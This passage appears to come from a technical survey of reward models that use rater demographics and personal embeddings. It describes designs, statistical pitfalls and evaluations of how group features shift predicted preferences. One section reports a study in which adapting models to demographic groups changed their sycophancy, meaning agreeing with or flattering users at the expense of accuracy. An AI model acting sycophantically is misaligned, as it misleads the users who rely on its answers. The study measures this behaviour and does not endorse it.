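Xu and colleagues argue that a single network may fit the dominant groups and neglect the rest. Their model, DEM-MoE, contains several sub-networks called experts, as many as there are demographic groups. It works as follows:

1. The model joins the embeddings of the text, the rater and the rater's demographics into one list v.
2. A small "gate" turns v into a share for each expert, using p = softmax(Wv + b). The softmax function makes the shares positive and makes them sum to 1.
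3. The model keeps the two or three experts with the largest shares and ignores the rest.
4. Each chosen expert processes v. The model weights the outputs by the experts' shares, adds them up and converts the result into a predicted rating.

To keep the gate from sending everything to the same few experts, the training loss penalizes very uneven use of the experts and similar outputs from different experts. In a reward model, the text would be a prompt and a response.

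Xu and colleagues compared DEM-MoE with five other models, including a version of jury learning with a newer text model. They calculated the error separately for each demographic characteristic:

| Ratings | How DEM-MoE did |
|---|---|
| Toxicity | Best for every characteristic |
| Offensiveness | Best for every characteristic except race |
| Doctors' communication | Best for every characteristic except gender, where it tied with the best |
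| Politeness | Tied with the best for gender and education |
| Chatbot safety | Worse than the trained LLaMA model |

They conclude that this design helps when raters disagree a lot, demographics predict their ratings and each combination of characteristics has many ratings. The last condition may matter less than the other two. DEM-MoE still did well on the data on doctors, which had only about 16 ratings per combination, compared with about 213 in the toxicity data.

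It is uncertain how well the model would perform on new raters. In four of the datasets, 85–92% of raters appeared in both the training and test sets (40% for toxicity), and the model had an embedding for each of them, so some of its success may come from what it learned about individual raters.

Adding ratings simulated by LLaMA-3.3-70B to the training data helped with ratings of offensiveness and chatbot safety but not of doctors' communication. Simulated raters picked at random helped more than ones picked to cover a range of demographic views, so simulation isn't a dependable way to fill in missing groups.

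### An embedding for each rater, with a generic fallback

Recorded features miss tastes that nobody asked about. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, add an embedding that the model learns from each rater's own choices. They call the method P-RLHF. The embedding for rater i is

e_i = e_0 + o_i,

where everyone shares e_0 and o_i is that rater's own offset. The model places e_i in front of the text, along with any written profile, as if it were a few extra words. The extra "words" interact with the response in the same way as real ones. For an unseen person it uses e_0 and the profile, if there is one.

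Training needs to make e_0 useful without any offset. Li and colleagues therefore compute the loss twice for every comparison, once with the rater's embedding and once with the generic one:

Loss = α·Loss(e_i) + (1 − α)·Loss(e_0).

They set α to 0.5 in their first experiments. They applied the two-part loss to DPO rather than to a separate reward model, but it would also work for ψ.

A full embedding of ten extra "words" takes 40,960 numbers per rater in a model that represents each word by 4,096 numbers. Li and colleagues also propose a more compact version, in which all raters share K embeddings and each rater has only K weights for mixing them.

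Their first test used ten raters and summaries of Reddit posts. They relabelled the data so that seven raters always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. Given the embeddings of those three, the trained model wrote nothing, although no summary in the training data was empty. Li and colleagues consider this correct, since a rater who always picks the shorter text implies an unlimited reward for shortness. The result also shows that comparisons can reveal the direction of a preference without revealing where it stops. With the generic embedding, the model wrote long summaries, like an ordinary pooled model. Using that embedding for new users therefore brings back the problem that rater features were meant to solve, unless a written profile corrects it.

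On PRISM, GPT-4o played each user and judged the answers. The P-RLHF model won in 62–66% of 76 cases against an ordinary model that also received the users' profiles. This is modest evidence, because a sample of 76 has a margin of error of about 11 points and ties counted as wins for both sides. A version with embeddings but no profiles scored 51% on the same 20 users and 65% on a larger sample of 70.

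### Personal weights on shared properties of responses

Barreto and colleagues give each person a set of weights on properties that every response has to some degree:

r_i(x, y) = w_i1·φ_1(x, y) + … + w_id·φ_d(x, y).

The paper calls the φ terms "reward features". The name is confusing here because these are properties of responses, while the rater features f_i are facts about people.

Suppose the two properties are detail and humour. Response A scores 3 for detail and 0 for humour, and B scores 1 and 2. A person with weights (1, 0.5) values A at 3 and B at 2, so the gap is 1 and the model predicts a 73% chance that they choose A. For a person with weights (0.5, 1), the values are 1.5 and 2.5, and the chance falls to 27%. In practice, the model learns φ and the raters' weights together from comparisons labelled with rater identifiers, without anyone naming the properties.

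For a new person, the developer freezes φ and fits only the weights, using 10–30 comparisons. This is ordinary logistic regression, which is convex and quick to compute. Barreto and colleagues don't predict the weights from recorded features, but a developer could do so by setting w_i = M·f_i and learning the matrix M. The weights for a person who has never rated anything could then be computed from their profile alone.

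Barreto and colleagues also studied how many raters such models need. Let m be the number of raters and n the number of comparisons from each. They prove a limit on how far a model's loss on the training data can be from its loss on the whole population. When m is large, the limit is roughly

√(2·ln(2/δ)·(V_within/n + V_between)/m),

where δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. V_within measures how much the loss varies between one rater's comparisons, and V_between how much the average loss varies between raters. More comparisons per rater reduce only the first part. If the two variances are equal, 3,000 comparisons from 100 raters give a limit about 2.8 times as high as 3,000 comparisons from 1,000 raters.

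For a fixed budget, the limit is lowest with one comparison from each rater. That suits a model that predicts from recorded features. A model that fits weights or embeddings for each rater needs several comparisons from each, so its developer has to balance the number of raters against the number of comparisons per rater. The theory also implies that if all raters agree, a model that distinguishes between them has no advantage and may need more data.

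The main experiments used a small language model, Gemma 1.1 2B, and artificial raters who each liked or disliked 13 properties, such as length and the number of adverbs. After ten comparisons from a new rater, the model predicted about 70% of that rater's other choices. Refitting the last layer of a finished pooled reward model for each rater worked no better than leaving it unchanged. Pooled training had evidently not kept the properties on which raters differed, so developers should include rater information from the start. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two commercial models from 2024, did no better than chance when given the ten comparisons in their prompts.

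These artificial raters suit the method unusually well, because their preferences really are weighted sums of fixed properties. In a second test, existing reward models served as the raters, and the method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. But the researchers kept only items on which at least three simulated raters disagreed with the majority, and neither test used human ratings.

### Partial pooling for small groups

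All these designs have to decide how far to trust a small group's data. Using only the group's own ratings gives an unbiased but erratic estimate, and using everybody's gives a stable estimate that ignores the group. Statisticians call the compromise partial pooling, or shrinkage:

estimate = ω·(group's own average) + (1 − ω)·(overall average), with ω = τ² / (τ² + V).

Here τ² is the variance of the true averages across groups, and V is the sampling variance of the group's average. For n raters with individual variance σ², V equals σ²/n.

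Suppose raters use a 100-point scale and score A 10 points above B on average. The true gap has a standard deviation of 10 between groups and 30 between individuals within a group. In one group, 9 raters score B 10 points above A on average. V is then 900/9 = 100, so ω = 0.5 and the estimate is 0.5·(−10) + 0.5·10 = 0. If 81 raters had given the same average, ω would be 0.9 and the estimate would be −8.

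For groups of 9, the expected squared error is 100 with the group's own average, 100 with the overall average and 50 with partial pooling. But partial pooling doesn't help every group. If a group's true gap from the overall average is −20, partial pooling introduces a bias of 10 points, and the expected squared error is 10² + 0.5²·100 = 125. With these numbers, partial pooling is worse than using the group's own average for any group whose true gap is more than about 17 points in either direction. The groups harmed are small ones with unusual views, which are often the reason for collecting rater features.

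Raj applied the formula to the slopes and offsets of 1,394 PRISM raters. The typical error was 25.5 points with one slope and offset for everyone, 23.7 with separate ones for each rater and 23.3 with partial pooling. Partial pooling became more accurate than the single fit at five ratings per rater, while separate fits needed about 20 to match the single fit. Partial pooling still made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. Raj recommends a special check on minority raters if decisions depend on extreme views.

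Of the six rater features he tested, only gender had a statistically reliable relation with these slopes or offsets, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets. This suggests that demographics are weak predictors of how someone uses a rating scale. The result has no bearing on whether demographics help predict which response a person prefers.

In a neural network, a developer can get a similar effect by penalising large offsets o_i. It's usually better to shrink a narrow group's estimate towards what its broader characteristics predict than towards the overall average. For example, the estimate for older Kenyan women would start from the estimates for older people, for women and for Kenyans.

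### Faults in training and their signs

A reward model may not use a rater's profile at all if the text alone is informative enough. A developer can test for this by giving each rater someone else's profile and retraining. If the error hardly changes, the model probably wasn't using the profiles. This doesn't prove that the features are useless, because a different design may use them better. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Orlikowski and colleagues, who gave each demographic group its own layer and found no improvement over randomly shuffled groups. The 2026 paper reports a different conclusion from the same toxicity data. A developer should first check that the features interact with the response, and then try training on more items that divide raters.

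A reward model can memorise individual raters when their profiles are detailed, because many of those profiles belong to only one rater. The model could then learn that person's habits and attribute them to a combination of age, race and politics. Its error would be low for raters in the training data and much higher for new raters. To detect this, the developer has to keep some raters out of training altogether, which the tests of jury learning and DEM-MoE didn't do. Coarser categories, smaller embeddings, stronger shrinkage and hiding the profile in a random share of training examples all help reduce memorisation.

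When raters write their own prompts, their features can be confounded with the prompts they judge. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine medical experts who ask about specialised topics and prefer technical answers, alongside other users who do neither. Suppose experts contribute 90 of 100 comparisons on a specialised topic and choose the technical answer 80% of the time, while other users contribute 10 and choose it 30% of the time. A pooled model learns that the technical answer is preferred in 75% of comparisons on this topic, so a non-expert who asks about it later gets a technical answer.

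Adding expertise as a feature removes this bias in principle, but only if experts and non-experts judged similar material. With only ten comparisons from non-experts, the margin of error around their 30% is about 28 percentage points. If non-experts had contributed none, ψ could only extrapolate from their preferences on other topics. PRISM has this weakness because its raters chose their own subjects. The same problem arises if a developer recruits older raters last and shows them responses from a newer AI system, because ψ can't separate the effect of age from the effect of the system.

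A cross-tabulation of rater groups against topics and response sources shows that some combinations have almost no ratings. More training won't supply the missing ratings, so the developer needs to give raters from every group a shared set of randomly assigned prompts and responses.

### Choosing a design

For a collective rating, putting rater features in the prompt is a sensible first attempt, with joined embeddings as a comparison, because both designs need only a profile. Embeddings and weights for individual raters are more useful for personalisation, or for finding out how much disagreement the recorded features don't explain.

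| Design | What the developer adds | Data it needs | Someone who never rated | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features in the prompt | A written description, and perhaps a small set of trainable weights | Profiles that can be put into words | Needs only a description | First attempt; written values; incomplete profiles |
| Joined feature embeddings | A short list of numbers per category, and layers that combine it with the text | Many ratings for each category | Uses category embeddings | A few fixed categories that match a census |
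| Expert sub-networks | Several experts, a gate and extra loss terms | A large dataset with strong demographic differences | Uses demographic embeddings, with little evidence for strangers | Groups that judge in clearly different ways |
| Embedding per rater | Up to tens of thousands of numbers per rater, or weights on shared embeddings | Identifiers and repeated judgements | Uses the generic embedding and any written profile | Personalisation for returning users |
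| Personal weights on response properties | About 32 weights per person | Identifiers, many raters and several comparisons from each | Needs 10–30 comparisons, or weights predicted from features | Varied tastes that follow common dimensions |

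## Measuring how a group feature shifts a predicted preference

The feature shift is how far a predicted preference moves when one rater feature, such as age, changes while the prompt and responses stay the same. It shows what the model has learned about a group. Comparing it with real judgements from that group shows whether the model has learned this correctly.

### The procedure

Write d(f) = ψ(x, f, A) − ψ(x, f, B) for the predicted gap between two responses, for a rater with features f. The measurement has six steps:

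1. Pick a prompt, two responses and a rater's profile f. Compute d(f) and the predicted probability σ(d(f)).
2. Change one feature to get f′, leave everything else alone, and compute both numbers again.
3. Record the change in the gap, d(f′) − d(f), and the change in probability, σ(d(f′)) − σ(d(f)).
4. Repeat for many prompts and profiles, and average the results.
5. Attach an interval to the average.
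6. Compare the predicted difference between groups with the difference between human raters on the same prompts.

In the example of the two age groups, changing the rater's age from older to younger raises the probability of preferring A from 40% to 80%, a shift of 40 percentage points. This multiplies the odds by 6, so the gap rises by ln 6 = 1.79.

Both numbers are worth recording, because the same change in the gap can shift the share of raters who prefer A by very different amounts. If 95% of older raters already preferred A, adding 1.79 to the gap would raise that share only to 99%.

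Opposite shifts can cancel in the average, for example if younger raters like jokes in casual conversations but dislike them in medical advice. The average is also meaningless if the labels A and B are arbitrary, so A should always be the response with more of some chosen property, such as formality. A developer can also average the absolute values of the shifts, but this average is above zero even for a useless feature. Retraining ψ with the feature shuffled among the raters shows how large the average would be if the feature were useless.

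Suppose the shifts on 200 prompts have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 1.2. The standard error is 1.2/√200 ≈ 0.085, which gives a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.47. This interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. A different sample of raters would have produced a different ψ, so the developer should also resample the raters with replacement and retrain on each new sample. For small groups, the uncertainty from the choice of raters may well be larger.

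The human difference is uncertain too. If 100 younger and 100 older raters judged the pair in the example, a measured gap of 40 points would have a margin of error of about 12 points, so a single pair is a weak test. With many pairs, the developer can plot the human difference against the predicted difference and fit a line. A slope of 1 means the predicted differences are the right size on average, and a slope of 0.5 means the real differences are half as large as predicted.

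### Why the shift is an association

A feature shift of 40 points for age doesn't show that ageing changes anyone's preference. Suppose that, at any age, 90% of daily chatbot users and 30% of other people prefer A. If five in six younger raters and one in six older raters use chatbots daily, 80% of the younger raters and 40% of the older ones will prefer A. A reward model that takes only age as an input will show a shift of 40 points. One that also takes chatbot use as an input could show no shift for age, because age adds no information once chatbot use is known.

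The developer therefore has to decide which of two quantities to measure. Changing age while holding chatbot use fixed isolates what age adds to the other recorded features. Comparing the average prediction for the real profiles of younger raters with the average for those of older raters gives the whole difference between the groups. Only this second quantity should match the raw difference between human groups. In the example, it remains 40 points after the developer adds chatbot use to the model.

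Changing a single feature can also produce a profile that fits almost no real person. If the developer takes the profile of a retired widow with grandchildren and changes her age from 72 to 22, ψ will still return a number, but it was trained on nobody like her, so the number reflects how the network extrapolates rather than what any group of people thinks. The developer can count the real raters who fit each altered profile and leave out profiles that fit few or no raters. The developer can also change linked features together by swapping in the whole profile of a real younger rater.

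### How far human groups differ

The example's shift of 1.79 is large compared with the differences that Ali, Zhao and colleagues found in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025). They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias, giving 27,375 ratings. All the prompts concerned gender, and an uncensored language model wrote the responses. Everyone's items came at random from the same pool, so differences in topic are unlikely to explain the results.

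The researchers estimated how each trait was associated with the ratings while holding the other recorded traits constant. Their statistical model estimates differences in odds, so "18% less toxic" probably means that the odds of a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower. The last two columns convert the percentages on that assumption.

| Raters compared | Reported difference | Change in log-odds | A probability of 50% becomes |
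|---|---|---|---|
| Men with women | Toxicity 18% lower | −0.20 | 45% |
| Conservatives with liberals | Emotional awareness 27% higher | +0.24 | 56% |
| Black with White raters | Emotional awareness 44% higher | +0.36 | 59% |
| Aged 51–60 with 18–30 | Helpfulness 40.6% lower | −0.52 | 37% |

Ali and colleagues then trained separate language models on equal numbers of ratings from each group, using DPO and seven base models. GPT-4o-mini, a commercial language model, scored the trained models' responses. Training on women's ratings produced toxicity scores 3.5 percentage points lower than training on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 4.9 points higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 4.6 points higher after training on White raters' ratings than on Black raters'.

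The last two results are surprising because conservative and Black raters had given the higher ratings for emotional awareness. Raters who find most responses emotionally aware may provide a weaker training signal against the less aware ones. GPT-4o-mini may also apply a standard closer to that of liberal and White raters. Its 85% agreement with human experts doesn't rule this out, since the experts could share that standard. The experiment is good evidence that a group's ratings change the trained model, but much weaker evidence that one group's ratings make it better. The groups were also small, and the 138 Black raters could supply at most 690 ratings of each quality.

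The treatment of disagreement had a larger effect than the choice of group. At least two people had rated each response, and they disagreed in about 85% of cases. The table shows how far toxicity fell, compared with no training, under five ways of handling this:

| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All ratings | 24.2 |
| Average for each response | 22.9 |
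| Majority vote | 15.8 |
| One rater per response | 14.6 |
| Only responses on which everyone agreed | 3.9 |

Keeping every rating gives about three times as much training data as keeping one label per response, which could explain part of its advantage. But averaging also leaves one label per response and did almost as well, so majority voting seems to lose useful information as well as reducing the amount of data. The rating scale mattered less. Toxicity fell by 24.2 points with five-point ratings, 22.5 with three-point ratings and 19.8 with binary ones, although the binary version also dropped all neutral ratings.

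Using all ratings instead of a majority vote changed toxicity by 8.4 points, more than twice the difference between women's and men's ratings. Comparing groups therefore requires using the same scale and treating disagreement the same way for each group.

### Whose opinions a reward model favours without any features

A pooled reward model can already lean towards some groups before anyone adds a feature. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, audited seven open reward models with questions from American opinion surveys and from PRISM. The method treats each possible answer to a survey question as a response and converts the rewards into shares:

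share of answer c = e^(r(q, c)) / (sum of e^(r(q, c′)) over all answers c′).

It then compares these shares with the answers of a human group, on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match).

The overall match depended mainly on the reward model, ranging from 0.732 to 0.930 for all PRISM raters together. The order of the groups varied less between models. On the American surveys, the average rank correlation between reward models was 0.67, where 1 means every model ranked the groups identically. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups but only 0.3 for ethnic groups. The reward models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best, and some religious groups and people with strong political views worst.

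That ranking may partly reflect how divided each group is. If a reward model gives every answer nearly the same score, it will produce nearly equal shares, which will be closest to those of the most evenly split group, whatever its members believe. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* guards against this in its own tests by also checking whether a model's most likely answer is the group's most common one.

Elle also tried to steer the reward models by putting a description of a group before each question, in three formats. Most of the models matched the group better without the description. On a test of stereotypes, the descriptions made two of five models more likely to reward stereotyped sentences and one less likely. Most of the data date from the third quarter of 2024, so newer models may respond differently. These results apply only to descriptions added to a finished pooled reward model, not to a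 ψ trained with them from the start.

### Whom a demographic description helps

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* compares 23 open language models with 971 human raters who judged the offensiveness, politeness or intimacy of short texts. Each model rated the texts once without a profile and once with instructions to judge as a member of a given group.

Without a profile, the models matched White and college-educated raters best. For base models, which are trained only to continue text, adding a profile improved the match with every group. For models further trained to follow instructions, the average effect was close to zero. But when these models predicted offensiveness ratings, profiles of Black, Asian and female raters made the match worse. The profile of a Black woman moved the predictions further from Black women's ratings, by the equivalent of shifting 35% of the predicted probability one step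 along the five-point scale.

The paper also makes the comparison in step 6 of the procedure. It sets each group's difference from the average rater beside the change that the profile caused. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models trained to follow instructions gave these results:

| Task and group | Human difference | Change caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black raters | +0.052 | +0.080 |
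| Offensiveness, women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Offensiveness, White raters | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Politeness, Asian raters | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Intimacy, Black raters | +0.048 | +0.030 |

The profile exaggerated the difference for Black raters on offensiveness, invented one for women and reversed one for Asian raters on politeness.

Profiles sometimes improved the match for a reason unrelated to the group. Without a profile, the models gave the emails an average politeness of 0.38, while humans gave them 0.58. Most profiles raised the models' ratings, which brought them closer to those of all groups. Yet only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction the group actually differed. A developer who looked only at accuracy could conclude that the models had learned about these groups, when the profiles had mostly corrected a general underestimate of politeness.

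### Separating the crowd from the group

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, separate these two effects by dividing each judgement into three parts:

judgement = crowd baseline + group-specific shift + individual remainder.

The baseline is how a broad population would judge the text. The shift is how far people with a given profile depart from that baseline on this text. The remainder is whatever the profile can't explain. In the age example, with groups of equal size, the baseline is 60% for A and the shifts are +20 points for younger raters and −20 for older ones. If three quarters of the population were older, the baseline would be 50% and the shifts would be +30 and −10, but the difference between the groups would still be 40 points. A developer who reports shifts should therefore state which population the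 baseline describes.

Wang and colleagues had language models estimate the baseline and the direction of the shift before predicting whether a rater would find a text offensive. One version received only the text, a second also received the rater's profile, and a third had to reason explicitly about how the text might affect someone with that profile.

Rater profiles improved the baseline, even though the baseline doesn't depend on who the rater is. With profiles and explicit reasoning, the average squared error fell from 0.065 to 0.050 for models that received instructions but no extra training. Without profiles, these models overestimated agreement. They predicted that 37.1% of the texts would draw objections from fewer than 10% of people, but only 16.8% did. With profiles and reasoning, the predicted share fell to 25.6%. Describing a particular kind of rater seems to make the models predict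 more disagreement.

The evidence for the group-specific shift is weaker. Models that received a profile but did not reason about it predicted no shift in the vast majority of cases. With reasoning, the predicted shifts followed the groups' general tendencies to find texts more or less offensive. The researchers then removed these tendencies to test whether the models could also predict a group's reaction to a particular text. The best version predicted the direction of that reaction with an accuracy less than 4 percentage points above chance.

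This weakness matters more for a reward model than for a detector of offensive text, because a group's general tendency to give lower ratings cancels out in the difference between ψ's ratings of two responses. A developer should therefore measure how much the group feature changes that difference, even if ψ predicts each rating well.

### Three checks for stereotyping

A reward model can stereotype by treating a group's average as true of each member. In the age example, a system that gave A to every younger user would be wrong for 20% of them. To measure how well a feature predicts individual judgements, the developer can calculate the share of the variation in judgements that it explains. The overall variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the variance between the two groups is 0.2² = 0.04, so age explains only a sixth of the variation, despite the 40-point gap between the groups. In the three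 datasets that Wang and colleagues studied, no single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation between people who judged the same text. Two people from the same group were at most 3.1 percentage points more likely to agree than two from different groups.

The developer can detect exaggeration, a separate fault, from the slope in step 6. Including features for which the human groups hardly differ, such as gender in offensiveness ratings, helps because any sizeable predicted shift there is an error. The developer should fit a separate line for each group, since an overall slope of 1 could result from exaggeration for one group and understatement for another.

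A model can also predict a group's average correctly but miss the variation within the group. In one example from *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, four men and four women rated a comment about abortion laws on a five-point scale from "not offensive" to "very offensive". Two men chose the second point and two chose the third. Two women chose the first point, one chose the third and one chose the fifth. Both groups have the same average, but the women disagreed far more. To check for this, the developer can compare the whole distribution of predicted ratings with the distribution of human ratings. If the model predicts choices instead, the developer can take the pairs where ψ predicts 70% for a group and check whether about 70% of the group's members choose A.

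The distinction matters because raters within a group disagree substantially. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was between 0.33 and 0.44 in all six groups whose ratings they used for training.

### Sycophancy as a side effect

A model can match a group's opinions better and still behave worse on unrelated tasks. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, looked for changes in sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. They adapted each of four language models to each of 13 American groups, defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. They made 156 versions using three methods: describing the group in the prompt, training on the group's preferred answers, and DPO on pairs of preferred and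 rejected answers.

The training answers came from opinion surveys. For each question, the group's most common answer counted as preferred, and any other answer could serve as the rejected one, even if a large minority had chosen it. The researchers tested the models on seven measures of sycophancy. Some tests measured whether a model abandoned correct answers when a user objected. Others measured how far it validated people whose posts on a Reddit forum had led readers to judge them in the wrong. The tests avoided clues about the user's group, so a trained model couldn't adapt to the person it was answering.

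DPO made every group's opinions easier to predict, but the match for women improved about three times as much as the match for men. As a side effect, training on Republicans' answers reduced validation in all four base models, while training on Democrats' answers increased it in three. The Democrat versions also abandoned fewer correct answers when challenged and were less willing to accept the user's account of a conflict, so they were more sycophantic by one measure and less by others.

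These opposite movements make a single sycophancy score misleading. On average, the seven measures moved twice as far as their combined score suggested. Nine of the 52 DPO versions looked almost unchanged on the combined score, although at least one measure had moved by more than a standard deviation.

Some of what the study counts as sycophancy may be moral opinion. When the Democrat and Republican versions differed most about a post, the closest training examples were often opposite answers to the same survey question, and each version argued its own group's side. A model that validated the writer could therefore have been expressing a view it had learned rather than deferring to the user. Zhao and colleagues trained each version only once, so they don't know how much the results vary between training runs. They suggest repeating the experiment with randomly formed groups, which would show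 how much of the change comes from training on any set of opinions.

The experiment adapted each model to one group and did not use a separate reward model. Training on a collective reward that draws on many groups might have smaller or different side effects. The developer can check by running the same tests before and after training and reporting each measure separately.

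## Testing whether rater features improve prediction

After measuring how a feature shifts ψ's predictions, a developer still needs to test whether it improves them. Comparing how often ψ predicts a rater's choice correctly with and without the feature is not enough, because this count can stay the same even when two groups have really different preferences.

### Why accuracy can miss a real difference

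Suppose two equally large groups compare responses A and B, and 70% of the first group and 50% of the second prefer A. A pooled reward model predicts A for everyone and is right 60% of the time. A model that takes each rater's group as an input also predicts A for the first group and is right 70% of the time. For the second group, it is right 50% of the time whichever response it predicts. Its overall accuracy is therefore still 60%, despite the 20-point difference between the groups.

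In the earlier example, where 80% of younger raters and 40% of older ones prefer A, knowing the rater's age raises accuracy from 60% to 70%, because the model then predicts B for older raters, most of whom prefer it. A group feature can raise accuracy on a pair of responses only if the groups' majorities favour different responses.

The log-loss is more sensitive. It is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. This is the same formula as the training loss, applied to new judgements.

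| Share preferring A in each group | Accuracy, pooled | Accuracy, with group | Log-loss, pooled | Log-loss, with group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 60% | 60% | 0.673 | 0.652 |
| 80% and 40% | 60% | 70% | 0.673 | 0.587 |

Accuracy also fails to detect overconfidence. Suppose a model predicts that 95% of younger raters and 5% of older ones will choose A. It is still right 70% of the time, but its log-loss is 0.93, much worse than the pooled model's. It also predicts 50% overall support for A instead of 60%. These errors affect a collective rating because the welfare function W combines the predicted numbers, not just the predicted winners. A developer should therefore report the log-loss and check calibration by comparing the predicted share for each group with the share of its members who actually choose A.

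### Designing a fair test

The pooled model should be as good as the developer can make it, with the same architecture, training data and tuning as ψ. Otherwise, some of the features' apparent benefit may come from ψ being a better network. A good pooled model can learn something about raters from the prompts they write. For example, someone who asks for help with a sermon is probably religious, so a religion feature may add little on that prompt.

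The test should include new raters as well as new prompts and responses, because a collective rating depends on how well ψ predicts ratings for people who have not given any.

Two control models help to explain any improvement. The first trains on shuffled profiles, with each rater keeping the same wrong profile throughout. The second receives only an arbitrary identifier for each rater. A wrong profile that belongs to just one rater still works as an identifier, which is why the developer needs several comparisons:

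| Models compared | Raters in the test | What an improvement shows |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and no rater information | Familiar | Raters have stable tastes that the model can learn |
| Shuffled profiles and no rater information | Familiar | Profiles identify individual raters |
| Real profiles and shuffled profiles | Familiar | The content of the profiles helps |
| Real profiles and no rater information | New | The features help to predict strangers |

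Raters' consistency limits how accurately any model can predict their answers. Suppose every rater gives their usual answer with probability c and doesn't remember earlier answers. Two answers to the same question then match with probability c² + (1 − c)². If 82% of repeated answers match, c is 0.9, so a model that knew everyone's usual answer would be right 90% of the time. This ceiling is higher than the 82% rate at which raters agree with themselves. If a pooled model reaches 60% and ψ reaches 63%, the features have provided a tenth of the possible 30-point improvement.

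Detecting a small improvement in accuracy requires a large test set. If two models make different predictions for 10% of comparisons, measuring the difference in their accuracy to within half a percentage point takes about 15,000 comparisons. It takes more if each rater supplies many of them, because one person's answers aren't independent of each other.

### Familiar raters and new raters

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested predictions for both raters seen in training and new raters. They combined five American datasets, with 147,297 ratings from 2,614 raters, covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations. They trained Llama 3 8B, an open language model, to predict each rating, using the kind of output layer found in reward models. One version received only the text. The others also received the rater's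 demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary identifier for the rater, or both.

For familiar raters and new texts, demographics improved predictions slightly in all five tasks. Identifiers improved them much more, and adding demographics to the identifiers made no substantial difference. For new raters, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone. Identifiers didn't help either, as expected, because the new raters' identifiers weren't in the training data.

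To explain the gain for familiar raters, Orlikowski and colleagues compared raters whose combination of the four traits was unique in the test data with raters whose combination was common. Predictions improved most for raters with unique combinations and did not improve consistently for those with common ones. The model had apparently learned to recognise individuals from their traits, which does not help it predict the ratings of people it has not seen.

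The evidence about new raters is strongest for sentiment, where the model was trained on 1,036 raters and tested on 297. The safety task had only 86 training raters and 25 test raters, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of age or race. The researchers trained each version 30 times, but this mainly measures variation between training runs, not between samples of raters. The test of new raters also reused many of the training texts, whereas ψ will have to score new responses for new people.

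In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) compared how well demographics and information from a person's past ratings predict that person's other ratings. They trained on half the raters and tested on the other half. They also divided each person's ratings into two parts. To test the information from past ratings, they gave the model either the first part or a short description of the person's values that another language model had written from it, and had the model predict the second part.

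They measured usable information as the reduction in log-loss relative to a model given no information about the rater. In the example of the two age groups, the usable information in age is 0.673 − 0.587 = 0.086. On their four largest datasets, past ratings generally contained the most usable information, and value profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70% of it. Demographics usually gave only a small improvement, which was not statistically significant. The exception was OpinionQA, a set of American opinion surveys, where political affiliation predicted answers well and demographics did better than value profiles.

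Combining demographics with value profiles generally worked best, so each can contain information the other lacks. However, this kind of value profile requires past ratings, so it shares their limits.

### Predicting choices between AI responses

PRISM provides closer evidence for reward models, because its raters judged several AI systems' answers to the same prompt. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, a working paper, used these data to predict which of two responses a rater would score higher. Their pooled model relied on simple properties of the text, such as length, formatting and refusal language, and on which AI system had written it. It ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly for raters outside its training data. They then tested whether personal information could improve on this:

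| Change to the pooled model | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| Stated importance of qualities such as factuality | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Personal weights from the rater's other conversations | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
| Written wishes for how an AI system should behave | +0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
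| Written feedback on concrete matters such as length, from other conversations | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| The rater's taste for particular AI systems | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| A stronger pooled model with no personal information | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

The most useful personal information improved prediction less than an eighth as much as a stronger pooled model did. That model used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, and learned from pairs of responses instead of separate ratings. Training on pairs accounted for about a third of its advantage. A developer who made such changes while adding rater features could easily credit the features with the whole improvement.

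Adding demographics probably lowered accuracy because the model had many extra effects to estimate and fitted chance patterns in the training data. The size of the loss is uncertain. The test that Chen and colleagues originally planned used a slightly different baseline, and there adding demographics lowered accuracy by 0.32 points, with an interval that included zero.

Raters seem to differ in lasting ways. Chen and colleagues found strong statistical evidence that some people reward length more than others. But when they estimated each rater's weights from one half of that person's conversations and then from the other half, the average correlation between the two sets of weights was only 0.02. Simulations in which raters really differed by the estimated amount gave similarly low correlations, between 0.01 and 0.04. The typical rater had six conversations, which is too few to show what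 that person likes.

The kind of question matters too, and a developer may learn more by asking raters how long answers should be than by asking how important helpfulness is. Raters who gave a quality high priority tended to favour AI systems that other people saw as strong on that quality, but they didn't consistently favour responses with more of the text property meant to represent it. Comparing raters' actual stated priorities with 1,000 random reassignments of those priorities among raters showed no reliable advantage for the correct pairings. By contrast, people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations did give less weight to length.

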